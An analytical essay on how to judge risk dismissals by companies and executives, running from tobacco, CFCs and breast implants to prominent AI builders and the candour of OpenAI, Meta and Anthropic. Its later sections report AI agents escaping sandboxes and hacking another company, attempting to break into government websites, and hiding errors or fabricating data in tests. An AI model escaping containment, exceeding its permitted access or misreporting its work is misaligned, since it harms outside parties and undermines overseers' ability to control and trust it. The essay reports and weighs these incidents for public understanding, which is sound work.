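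These cases offer only a one-sided test of track record, because none of the speakers had a documented record of being right about risk and several had a record of being wrong. By 1994 the cigarette makers had been wrong about lung cancer for decades, which was a good reason to doubt what their executives said about nicotine. By 2015 the same was true of ExxonMobil's public doubts about warming. DuPont had wrongly told scientists that CFC sales were flat.

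A speaker with a poor record can still be right. Dow Corning had been wrong about how long its implants would last but was right about autoimmune disease. The biologists had been wrong in their earlier alarm, and their correction of it has held up. A record is most useful when the old question resembles the new one and the speaker has the same reasons to get it wrong. A good record can also mislead. Anyone who said each year of the housing boom that prices would not collapse nationwide would have been right every year until prices collapsed.

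### Hedges and the language of deceptive executives

Hedged wording is a poor guide to both sincerity and accuracy. The tobacco companies hedged insincerely, while the biologists at Asilomar probably meant their hedges. Joseph Cassano of AIG barely hedged and was wrong. Jim Caile of Motorola was just as confident about phone safety, and the evidence so far supports him.

Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, tested whether subtler cues work better, using calls in which American companies discuss their quarterly results with investors. Their transcripts, from September 2003 to May 2007, covered about 17,000 sets of remarks by chief executives and 16,000 by chief financial officers. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to correct the accounts discussed in it and the correction seemed serious. They used four definitions of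 "serious". The broadest covered about 14% of calls, and the strictest, which required enforcement action by the securities regulator, covered less than 2%.

The researchers counted words in 19 categories drawn from psychological research on lying, then built a statistical model that gave each speaker's remarks a deception score. They repeatedly fitted the model to nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, so that it was never tested on calls used to fit it. Their main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive call would score higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. This was 57% to 63% for chief executives and 58% to 67% for finance chiefs, depending on the definition of deception, compared with 50% for guessing. The model did at least as well as existing models based on the companies' financial figures.

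Deceptive chief executives and finance chiefs both appealed more often to general knowledge, with phrases such as "everybody knows". They also mentioned shareholder value less and used fewer mildly positive words. The chief executives used more extremely positive words and fewer words expressing anxiety, while the finance chiefs used more negations, such as "no" and "not".

Tentative words, the category closest to hedging, had no detectable connection with deception among chief executives. Among finance chiefs, the connection was weak and disappeared under the strictest definition of deception. Under the three looser definitions, finance chiefs also used more words expressing certainty when they were deceptive, so a confident tone was no better a sign of honesty than a tentative one.

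Even the model's best results would not justify calling anyone a liar. Under the strictest definition of deception, an investor who flagged the highest-scoring 10% of finance chiefs' sets of remarks would have caught 27% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. But deception of that kind was so rare that about 95 of every 100 flagged sets would not have been deceptive.

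Some of the cues were also unstable. When Larcker and Zakolyukina compared executives with their own usual way of speaking, appeals to general knowledge no longer predicted deception. They also acknowledge that they could not be certain the executives knew the accounts were wrong. The study would count a sincere executive who had been misled by staff as deceptive. The model may therefore have partly detected companies with bad accounts, whatever their leaders believed.

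Applying this to technological risk raises another problem. A quarterly account covers the past three months, and a finance chief can usually find out whether it is right. Someone who says that a new chemical will be harmless for thirty years may not know whether that is true, and would then have less to hide.

### How often alarms turn out to be false

A listener also needs to know how often alarms about technology are false. If most were false, it would be reasonable to believe the builders until strong evidence appeared against them. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which governments had acted against a risk that turned out not to exist. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms. Most came from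 a few books and reports, several of them by critics of regulation.

A case counted as a regulatory false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence had shown with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The phrase comes from a scale for climate science, where it means a probability of 67% to 95%. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner list their verdict on each case.

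| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were the 1976 US mass vaccination against swine flu, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precautionary action.

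Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study's criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he said, regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions were treated as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might be why the study found so few false alarms.

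Hansen and his co-authors published a response in the same issue of the journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that interpreting science involves some subjectivity and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. But they say that their method is transparent enough for others to repeat, and that they remain confident in the main finding because there are so many cases.

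That addresses the complaint that the verdicts are a matter of opinion better than it does the complaint that the bar for "real" was too low. Under their published criteria, a risk was real if there was a hazard and people or nature were exposed to it, however slight the damage. They counted acid rain as real because it had harmed some sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, although the same official assessment found no known damage to most forests. If Cox is right about a given case, it does not automatically become a false alarm. Calling a risk a false alarm requires good evidence of safety, so many cases would only move from "real" to "undecided".

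Four out of 88 is about 5%, but this does not mean that builders who dismiss a risk are wrong 95% of the time, because the definition leaves out every false alarm that regulators ignored. Hansen and Tickner report that large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, yet they do not count that case because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 undecided ones proved false, the total would be 47 out of 88, or 53%. That is unlikely, but it shows how much the 5% figure depends on how the study treats doubtful cases.

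The cases also don't suit this purpose. They are alarms that somebody had called false, so they exclude alarms that nobody disputed. They also aren't drawn from manufacturers' statements, and two of the four false alarms, swine flu and the crop disease, concerned natural threats that no manufacturer was denying. If a harm is real but far smaller than critics claimed, a dismissal can hold up, yet the study would still classify the harm as a real risk.

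Several of the risks dismissed in the seven histories appear on the list. Hansen and Tickner classify ozone loss, global warming and lung cancer from passive smoking as real risks. They classify breast implants and mobile phones as undecided, but they wrote before the largest recent studies of either. If autoimmune disease were the only concern, implants might now qualify as a false alarm, since the FDA restricted them and the evidence against a link has grown. However, implants also rupture, and some have caused a rare lymphoma, so a strict reader could put them with the cases where critics considered only some of the risks.

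The sociologist Allan Mazur got a very different figure when he re-examined an earlier researcher's list of 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971. He judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13, or 42%, were false alarms. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, whose publisher also published Mazur's book, explains that he chose old cases because later knowledge had made many of them easier to judge.

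Mazur also looked for signals of accuracy, but in the warnings rather than the replies to them. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often right when they appeared alone than when they appeared amid a run of other health scares. Exaggerated news coverage made no difference. According to Resources, Mazur acknowledged that Rachel Carson's attack on the pesticide DDT was an awkward case, because Carson wrote as a journalist and not from a research institution.

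Mazur's list consists of controversies that reached the public, and most worries about technology probably never do, so neither 5% nor 42% is a safe starting point for judging a new dismissal. The two figures do rule out the assumption that alarms about technology are nearly always false and, on Mazur's count, the assumption that they are nearly always true.

### Files that open in court

Nearly everything known about what companies said in private comes from lawsuits. In *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014) found 361 health studies published by April 2011 that were based on internal company documents. Of these, 350 (97%) relied on documents released through litigation, and 325 (90%) used documents from tobacco companies. Only 20 used documents from drug companies, the next largest group.

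Other industries show a similar pattern. *Unveiling chemical industry secrets* reviews 18 papers on chemical companies. Fifteen used documents that first emerged in lawsuits and seven used leaked memos; some used both. The archive used in *Evaluation of the strategies opioid manufacturers used to recruit health professionals* held more than 3 million documents by April 2023, all from lawsuits.

This creates selection on outcome, the bias that arises when people study cases because harm occurred or was alleged in court. To illustrate the size of the bias with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 companies each dismiss a risk, and that 200 are wrong and 800 are right. A damaging memo exists at 60% of the companies that are wrong (120) and 30% of those that are right (240). If every company's files were open, we would see that only a third of the companies with such a memo were wrong.

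Now suppose that lawsuits open the files of half the companies that are wrong but only 5% of those that are right. The public sees 60 memos from companies that were wrong and 12 from companies that were right, so 83% of the visible memos come from companies that were wrong. A reader who learned about memos from court cases would greatly overestimate how strongly a memo suggests that a company is wrong. The memo's likelihood ratio is still 2 in this example, but the reader overestimates how often companies are wrong to begin with.

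If people are more likely to sue after a damaging memo has leaked, the ratio itself is also distorted, because companies that were right about the risk end up in court if they had embarrassing papers and go unnoticed otherwise. Researchers know very little about how often staff at a harmless business write something that would look terrible to a jury.

The studies also concentrate on motive. Wieland and colleagues found that 90% of the studies examined companies' strategies for promoting themselves and their products, while only 20% used figures from the companies' own research. The literature therefore provides much better evidence of executives' worries about their image than of their laboratories' findings.

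The seven cases have the same weakness more obviously. Somebody chose them to include four failures and three successes, so their 57% failure rate can't show how often dismissals fail in general. They are also famous, and a correct dismissal that was never seriously challenged is unlikely to become famous.

Seven cases are also too few to identify a reliable signal. Suppose six signals were worthless, with a coin toss deciding whether each appeared in each case. Any one signal would have a 12.5% chance (16 in 128) of matching the outcomes, or their exact opposite, with at most one exception. The chance that at least one of the six would do so is about 55%. A pattern that looks impressive is therefore more likely than not to appear by luck, and the unknowns in the table leave even more room for chance.

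The case for trusting records of harm more than publicity plans therefore rests mainly on reasoning about what each kind of document depends on, and the histories only illustrate it. To measure how well any signal works, researchers would need a list of dismissals compiled before anyone knew which would prove wrong, and the private papers of companies that had never been sued.

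## AI builders who say catastrophe is far-fetched

Some of the best-known people in AI say it will not escape human control or wipe out humanity. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Jensen Huang repeated this in autumn 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, who used to agree with them, now treats loss of control as a real problem but still complains about "doom". No leaked files seem to show what any of the four privately thinks about extinction, so listeners have to go by their public arguments, careers and past forecasts.

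Two events had revived the argument. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and wrote that employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

### Science fiction and zero per cent

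LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he left to found AMI Labs. In October 2024, while still at Meta, he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he wasn't worried "at all" about extinction and had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. In his view, OpenAI's agents did what people had asked and got out because their sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) were "leaky and horribly designed".

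He gave more of his reasoning in Seoul on 12 October, as reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly repeats what people already know. He argued that because AI improves gradually, field by field, no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

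The exception for software is important because writing software is the skill an AI would most need to improve itself. Gradual progress is reassuring only if people notice trouble and can still stop it. People who fear a catastrophe could accept the comparison to jets and reply that nobody yet knows what the proper standards for a superhuman AI would be.

Andrew Ng helped start Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and the teaching company Coursera. In 2015, as chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026), he told a forum at the US Senate in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science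 fiction than science" and said the industry was stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation.

Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is very low, about a tenth of the risk that the philosopher Toby Ord gives for an asteroid or comet destroying humanity's future over the same period. To justify it, Ng would also have to be almost certain that he understands the subject. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that he has misjudged it, and the risk in that case is 1%, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, a hundred times his estimate.

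Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI. In July 2026 he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*). In a CBS interview broadcast on 20 September, he said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. Four days later, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) quoted him as saying that existential fears were "not grounded on science".

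Huang's argument is mainly about remedies. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he considers safety concerns legitimate but sees them as a job for engineers, and that he thinks governments should apply existing laws before writing new ones. On 28 September Nvidia launched software and hardware for confining AI agents, and Huang said society would get the full benefit of AI only "if we solve AI safety". Someone can consistently think that runaway agents will do expensive damage but won't kill everyone. However, Huang has offered much more argument for the first belief than for the second.

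### Zuckerberg's partial change of mind

In July 2017 Zuckerberg said that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios about AI were "pretty irresponsible". According to Knapp's *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (2026), he similarly told The New York Times in July 2026 that other laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that the debate needed "realism".

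Two weeks later he published a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which took the danger much more seriously. He described how a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". He now mostly disputes what to do about the danger, though in 2017 he had denied that there was much to fear.

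Zuckerberg argues that if billions of people each have a capable AI agent working for them, and several companies have competing models, the systems will check one another, as rival interests do in a democracy. He wants most computing power to serve people's own goals, with a smaller share for AI that improves itself. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a laboratory to train a powerful model and keep it to itself.

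If one self-improving system could outweigh all the others, as in his own scenario, distributing weaker agents widely would not restrain it. He replies that companies should build enough computing power to prevent this, and that several of them might reach self-improvement at about the same time. He also argues that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, companies will by definition have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people want it to. That doesn't follow, because hundreds of millions of people can use a product that is unsafe, as they did with cigarettes.

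Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that Zuckerberg recasts safety as a question of who holds power, when the more basic question is whether anyone can control the systems. His own AI chief, Alexandr Wang, now sounds much closer to the people Zuckerberg criticises. On 22 November Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained self-improvement (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Because Wang was describing unconstrained self-improvement, his remark does not rule out Zuckerberg's plan, but he plainly did not dismiss the danger as science fiction.

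### What would change their minds

None of the four hedges much, but we can't infer much about their sincerity from that, because confident and tentative wording were both poor guides in the earlier cases. A more useful question is what evidence any of them would accept as proof that they were wrong.

Anyone will be able to check Huang's claim about 2030, but the result will hardly distinguish him from his opponents. A listener who starts out evenly split between Huang's 0% and a rival estimate of 10% would be only about 53% confident in Huang's figure after a safe 2030, because the rival estimate also gives the world a 90% chance of surviving that year.

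In May 2024 LeCun wrote that researchers needed the beginnings of a design for an AI smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people. As a condition for worrying, this is about as vague as DuPont's "reputable evidence". AI can already write software and prove theorems, which a cat can't, but it can't yet catch a mouse, so LeCun can decide for himself when a machine has passed the cat. His explanation of the Hugging Face hack is easier to test. If leaky sandboxes were the whole problem, well-built ones should prevent such escapes, so repeated escapes from good sandboxes would count against him.

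In December 2023, Ng wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that he had tried and failed to get GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to kill everyone, for instance by giving it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war. But people who fear a catastrophe mostly worry about later, far more capable systems, and they too would have expected his attempt to fail. Like Dow Corning's 80-day study, Ng's test ended long before the feared harm could have appeared.

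Zuckerberg comes closest to a public commitment. If self-improving AI gives "any indication of harmful behavior", he writes in an essay, companies should "coordinate and adjust appropriately". He doesn't say what would count as an indication, who would decide, or whether adjusting could mean stopping. He published the essay days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*), and he does not mention the incident in the essay.

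### Money and a change of employer

All four have a great deal of money in AI, so a financial stake alone doesn't show whether a dismissal is sincere or reputation-driven. Statements a speaker made before acquiring the stake, or after leaving an employer, are more informative. Huang and Zuckerberg have run the companies they founded throughout, so this signal isn't available for them.

LeCun's best-known dismissals date from after he joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013, but he has kept to them since leaving. If he had only been repeating the company line, he could have dropped it when he left, and he might have won a lot of attention by joining his fellow prizewinners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are deeply worried. This is fairly good evidence that he means it. The evidence would be stronger if he had moved somewhere with no stake in the question. AMI Labs is working on a different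 kind of AI, which learns to predict what happens in the physical world, and it gains if investors think that today's language models are a dead end.

Ng has likewise kept his view since leaving Baidu in 2017, though he has continued to found and fund AI businesses. Huang's incentives are mixed. Nvidia would lose sales if fear slowed the industry, but as Hong points out, it would also lose sales if people didn't fear rogue agents, because security against them also requires chips.

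Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who works at Inria, a French public research institute, has less at stake than Huang. In the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said the fear of it was very harmful as a dominant public topic. In 2019 he had objected to the label "artificial intelligence" because he expected it to cause hysteria. So people can reach the sceptics' view without a chip company to protect, which makes Huang's sincerity easier to believe, though he may still be wrong.

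The sceptics disagree about whether their opponents are sincere. Huang says that people who warn of the end of the world while building the technology "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and Ng says they want rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind the big companies. LeCun calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded", which would make Amodei sincere, and describes the warnings as the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Constantin's publication found imitation but no sign of coordination in the wave of alarm after Coxon's resignation. Even if Huang and Ng were right about the motives, the warnings could still be true, just as the phone industry's self-serving reassurance has held up so far.

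### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast about AI and extinction, but the four have made other predictions about AI.

| Speaker | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2016 | Machines will learn most of what they know from unlabelled data | Right |
| LeCun, 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Wrong within about a year |
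| Ng, 2016 | AI can soon automate most tasks that take a person under a second of thought | Largely right |
| Ng, 2018 | Self-driving cars "are here" | Too early; the start-up concerned closed in 2019 |
| Huang, 2024 | AI will pass any test people take within five years | Not due until 2029 |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | AI will probably do a mid-level engineer's work that year | Right direction, somewhat early |

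Only LeCun's mistake bears closely on the dismissals. He thinks catastrophe is far off partly because language models understand so little of the physical world, but in 2022 he underestimated what they could learn from text, an error that made them look less dangerous. He may still be right that they can't plan or act in unfamiliar surroundings the way an animal can. Ng and Zuckerberg instead expected too much too soon, so their records show no habit of playing AI down.

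These are a few predictions, chosen because people remember them. The Forecasting Research Institute has a much better sample from a 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range political and economic questions) estimated the risks of human extinction. The typical specialist put the chance of AI causing it by 2100 at 3%. The typical superforecaster said 0.38%, which sounds dismissive but is 38,000 times as high as Ng's figure.

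In September 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-range questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who had forecast well in the short run were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

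That result will disappoint anyone hoping to settle the argument by track record. Goldman's eclipse test works because the astronomer uses the same theory for next year's eclipse as for the one in 2130. A forecaster who knows how fast test scores will rise may have no special insight into whether people can control a machine that passes all the tests. The superforecasters' errors about AI still count against their low estimates, because expecting slow progress was one reason to think the danger remote. But those errors are weaker evidence about how dangerous a capable AI would be. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) contends that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes their predictions less reliable. If so, listeners should discount LeCun and Huang as well as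 the people they criticise.

If money were driving the dismissals, researchers in industry should be less worried than academics. The best recent comparison comes from another of the institute's projects, which began surveying a panel of several hundred experts in 2025 and found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. But the questions were mostly about how fast AI would advance and spread, so they test the idea only indirectly. People in industry also have reasons to talk up progress, which could offset any wish to play down the danger.

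In a larger survey, of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5%. These answers are rough and shift with the wording of the question, and researchers who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Even so, a view that puts the risk at or near zero is well outside the middle of the field.

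### Meta's record on Instagram and teenagers

Meta has a longer record on another alleged harm, and Zuckerberg was in charge throughout. Critics say that Instagram and Facebook addict teenagers and damage their mental health. Lawsuits and leaks have revealed some of the company's files on this, so outsiders can compare what its researchers found with what it told the public.

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on internal Meta research leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In a 2019 slide, company researchers had written that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of the 12 difficulties in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. That correction is fair, though self-reports are also a poor way to measure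 whether an app made people feel worse.

Meta had run an experiment, which would be better evidence. In 2020 its researchers and the survey company Nielsen conducted a study called Project Mercury, in which some users gave up Facebook for a week. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, those users said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta stopped the project and published nothing. Staff attributed the results to bad publicity about social media, though one researcher insisted the study did show an effect, and another compared staying silent to what the tobacco companies had done. Meta has since said it ended the study because the method was flawed.

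The complaint about the method has some merit, because people know when they have given up Facebook, and anyone who has read that it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone. But researchers usually respond to a flawed experiment by running a better one. In January 2024 Zuckerberg told a Senate committee that the existing science had not shown social media to cause worse mental health in young people, and he did not mention that his company had dropped a study that suggested otherwise.

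Scientists still dispute how much harm social media does. In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though it thought social media could harm some young people. Zuckerberg told the Senate something close to the first conclusion a month later. In an independent experiment on adults, published in 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. The participants' well-being rose by about 0.09 of a standard deviation, a small gain.

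In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed thousands of violations, which carried a $375 million penalty, and in August the judge ordered it to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta disagrees with the verdict. A Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a young woman who says she became addicted to social media as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge let the $6 million verdict stand. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

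On 26 August, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, which ended a trial in Oakland, California, in its second week. Zuckerberg would probably have had to testify if it had continued. Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar protections for young users, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). It must also change how Instagram and Facebook work. The deal needed a court's approval, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). In late October, Meta also settled with a teenager who blamed its apps for damaging her mental health, as reported in Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*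 (2026).

The attorney general of the District of Columbia said that Meta had lied, since its "own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", according to News From The States. The attorney general was a litigant, and no court tested the claim in the settled case. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that represents families suing Meta, acknowledges in *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General* that the settlement is not an admission of liability. Meta said it had "partnered with state attorneys general to set a new industry standard", according to Newsday.

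The size of the payment proves little about the science. Breast implant makers agreed to pay $4.25 billion over a disease their product does not seem to cause, after juries sided with the women who sued. Meta's guaranteed payments average about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. A company might well pay that to keep its chief executive off the witness stand, even if it expected to win.

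It is not yet clear whether Meta was wrong to dismiss harm to teenagers, but its record of candour on the question is poor. That record has little bearing on LeCun, who ran AI research and was not responsible for Instagram. It matters more for Zuckerberg's promise that companies will watch self-improving AI for any sign of harmful behaviour and adjust. In 2020, Meta's researchers saw a possible sign of harm in an experiment the company had designed itself, and the company ended the experiment.

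## AI companies that admit danger: public statements against inside evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic both say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, but a company can admit that and still play down a particular problem in its own laboratory. A general warning carries little risk for a developer because it describes a whole industry and an uncertain future, whereas admitting that its latest model is hard to monitor could delay a release. The best evidence of candour is therefore how closely each company's public statements about particular risks match what its staff and outside examiners saw.

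### What large companies acknowledge

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Unmitigated?* that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies by stock market value acknowledged none of 24 AI risks in public documents (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). They examined 539 documents from the 100 largest companies and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model looked for passages acknowledging any of the risks, and people checked its classifications.

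The 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the largest 100 companies acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks each, compared with 2.9 for the whole hundred. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users. None of the 100 acknowledged that competition might push developers to neglect safety, although a panel of 272 experts had ranked this among the five most severe risks. Across all 24 risks, the number of companies that mentioned a risk had no detectable link to how severe the experts thought it was.

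Saying nothing about a risk is different from dismissing it, and a company may manage a risk without writing about it. Saeri and colleagues also collected most of their documents in early 2026, months before the Hugging Face hack. They sampled only publicly traded companies, which left out OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers best known for warning about their own technology. Some evidence is now available from inside those two companies.

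### Two emails at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to measure their capabilities or to keep them secure. The New York Times saw the messages and published the story on 29 September. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's republication of the story, reports that executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

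Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts immediately when outside researchers report a flaw. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the story, Pusateri also accepted that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. Independent researchers disputed his claim about how OpenAI responds to reported flaws, saying they had found ways to read employees' internal messages and users' chat logs and that OpenAI had at first disregarded them.

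In Trivers's account of the Challenger disaster, the engineers' worries never reached the people who decided to launch, but at OpenAI the worries did reach the executives. They reportedly responded by talking about the schedule, though an executive who thought the monitoring was good enough could have said so. Their response is fairly good evidence that they put the schedule first, but weaker evidence of what they believed about the danger, because a short reply about a deadline doesn't show that they had privately accepted the criticism.

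The emails also do not clearly contradict anything OpenAI was telling the public. To show that the company dismissed this risk insincerely, one would need a statement from the same months in which it called its monitoring adequate. Like the Dow Corning memo acknowledging a lack of long-term data, the emails suggest that OpenAI did not know whether its product was safe.

The later hack makes the two employees look prescient, but without it we would probably not have heard about their emails. This is selection on outcome again, since warnings presumably seldom reach a newspaper when no incident follows. That selection does not excuse the reply, because the employees were asking for better monitoring, not predicting a particular attack.

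OpenAI had by then begun publishing damaging evidence itself. In mid-September it disclosed six new incidents under a framework for reporting misalignment (The Irish Times, *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’*, 2026). The incidents included models hiding errors and making up data. The company also said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, 2026).

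These disclosures record what the systems did, so they are evidence about the danger whatever OpenAI's motives. The company had obvious reasons to publish them, since the hack had already embarrassed it and a firm that expects more bad news may prefer to release it on its own terms. OpenAI also chose which incidents to describe and how, so six is not a reliable count. By the end of September, more than a dozen incidents at the company were known, including some in which models tried to break into US government websites without being told to. Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed escapes from their own test environments.

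OpenAI's September statement about speed came after its models had attacked another company, while its executives' insistence on testing as quickly as possible came before. We would expect that order if the incident changed some minds, so the contrast between the two statements is weak evidence of hypocrisy. ExxonMobil, by contrast, kept running advertisements that expressed doubt for years after its own scientists had reported otherwise.

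### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The evidence about Anthropic concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. If each model helps build a better one, capabilities could grow faster than people can test them. In a risk report on the subject published on 14 August, Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its products and systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

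Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same report, which it gave to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

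The public sentence matched the central estimate, so this gap is much milder than the one between ExxonMobil's private research and its public advertising. Still, nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. By saying it was below a specific threshold, Anthropic gave readers a confidence that its own staff did not have. It left out a reason to think the figure was too high and a reason to think it was too low, but only the second would have alarmed anyone.

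METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had therefore understated how close it was to that threshold, which is different from hiding a dangerous model.

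METR published a second study the same day, on the pace of progress in October. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The pace on the main benchmark index had risen by a factor of 1.9, but that factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI.

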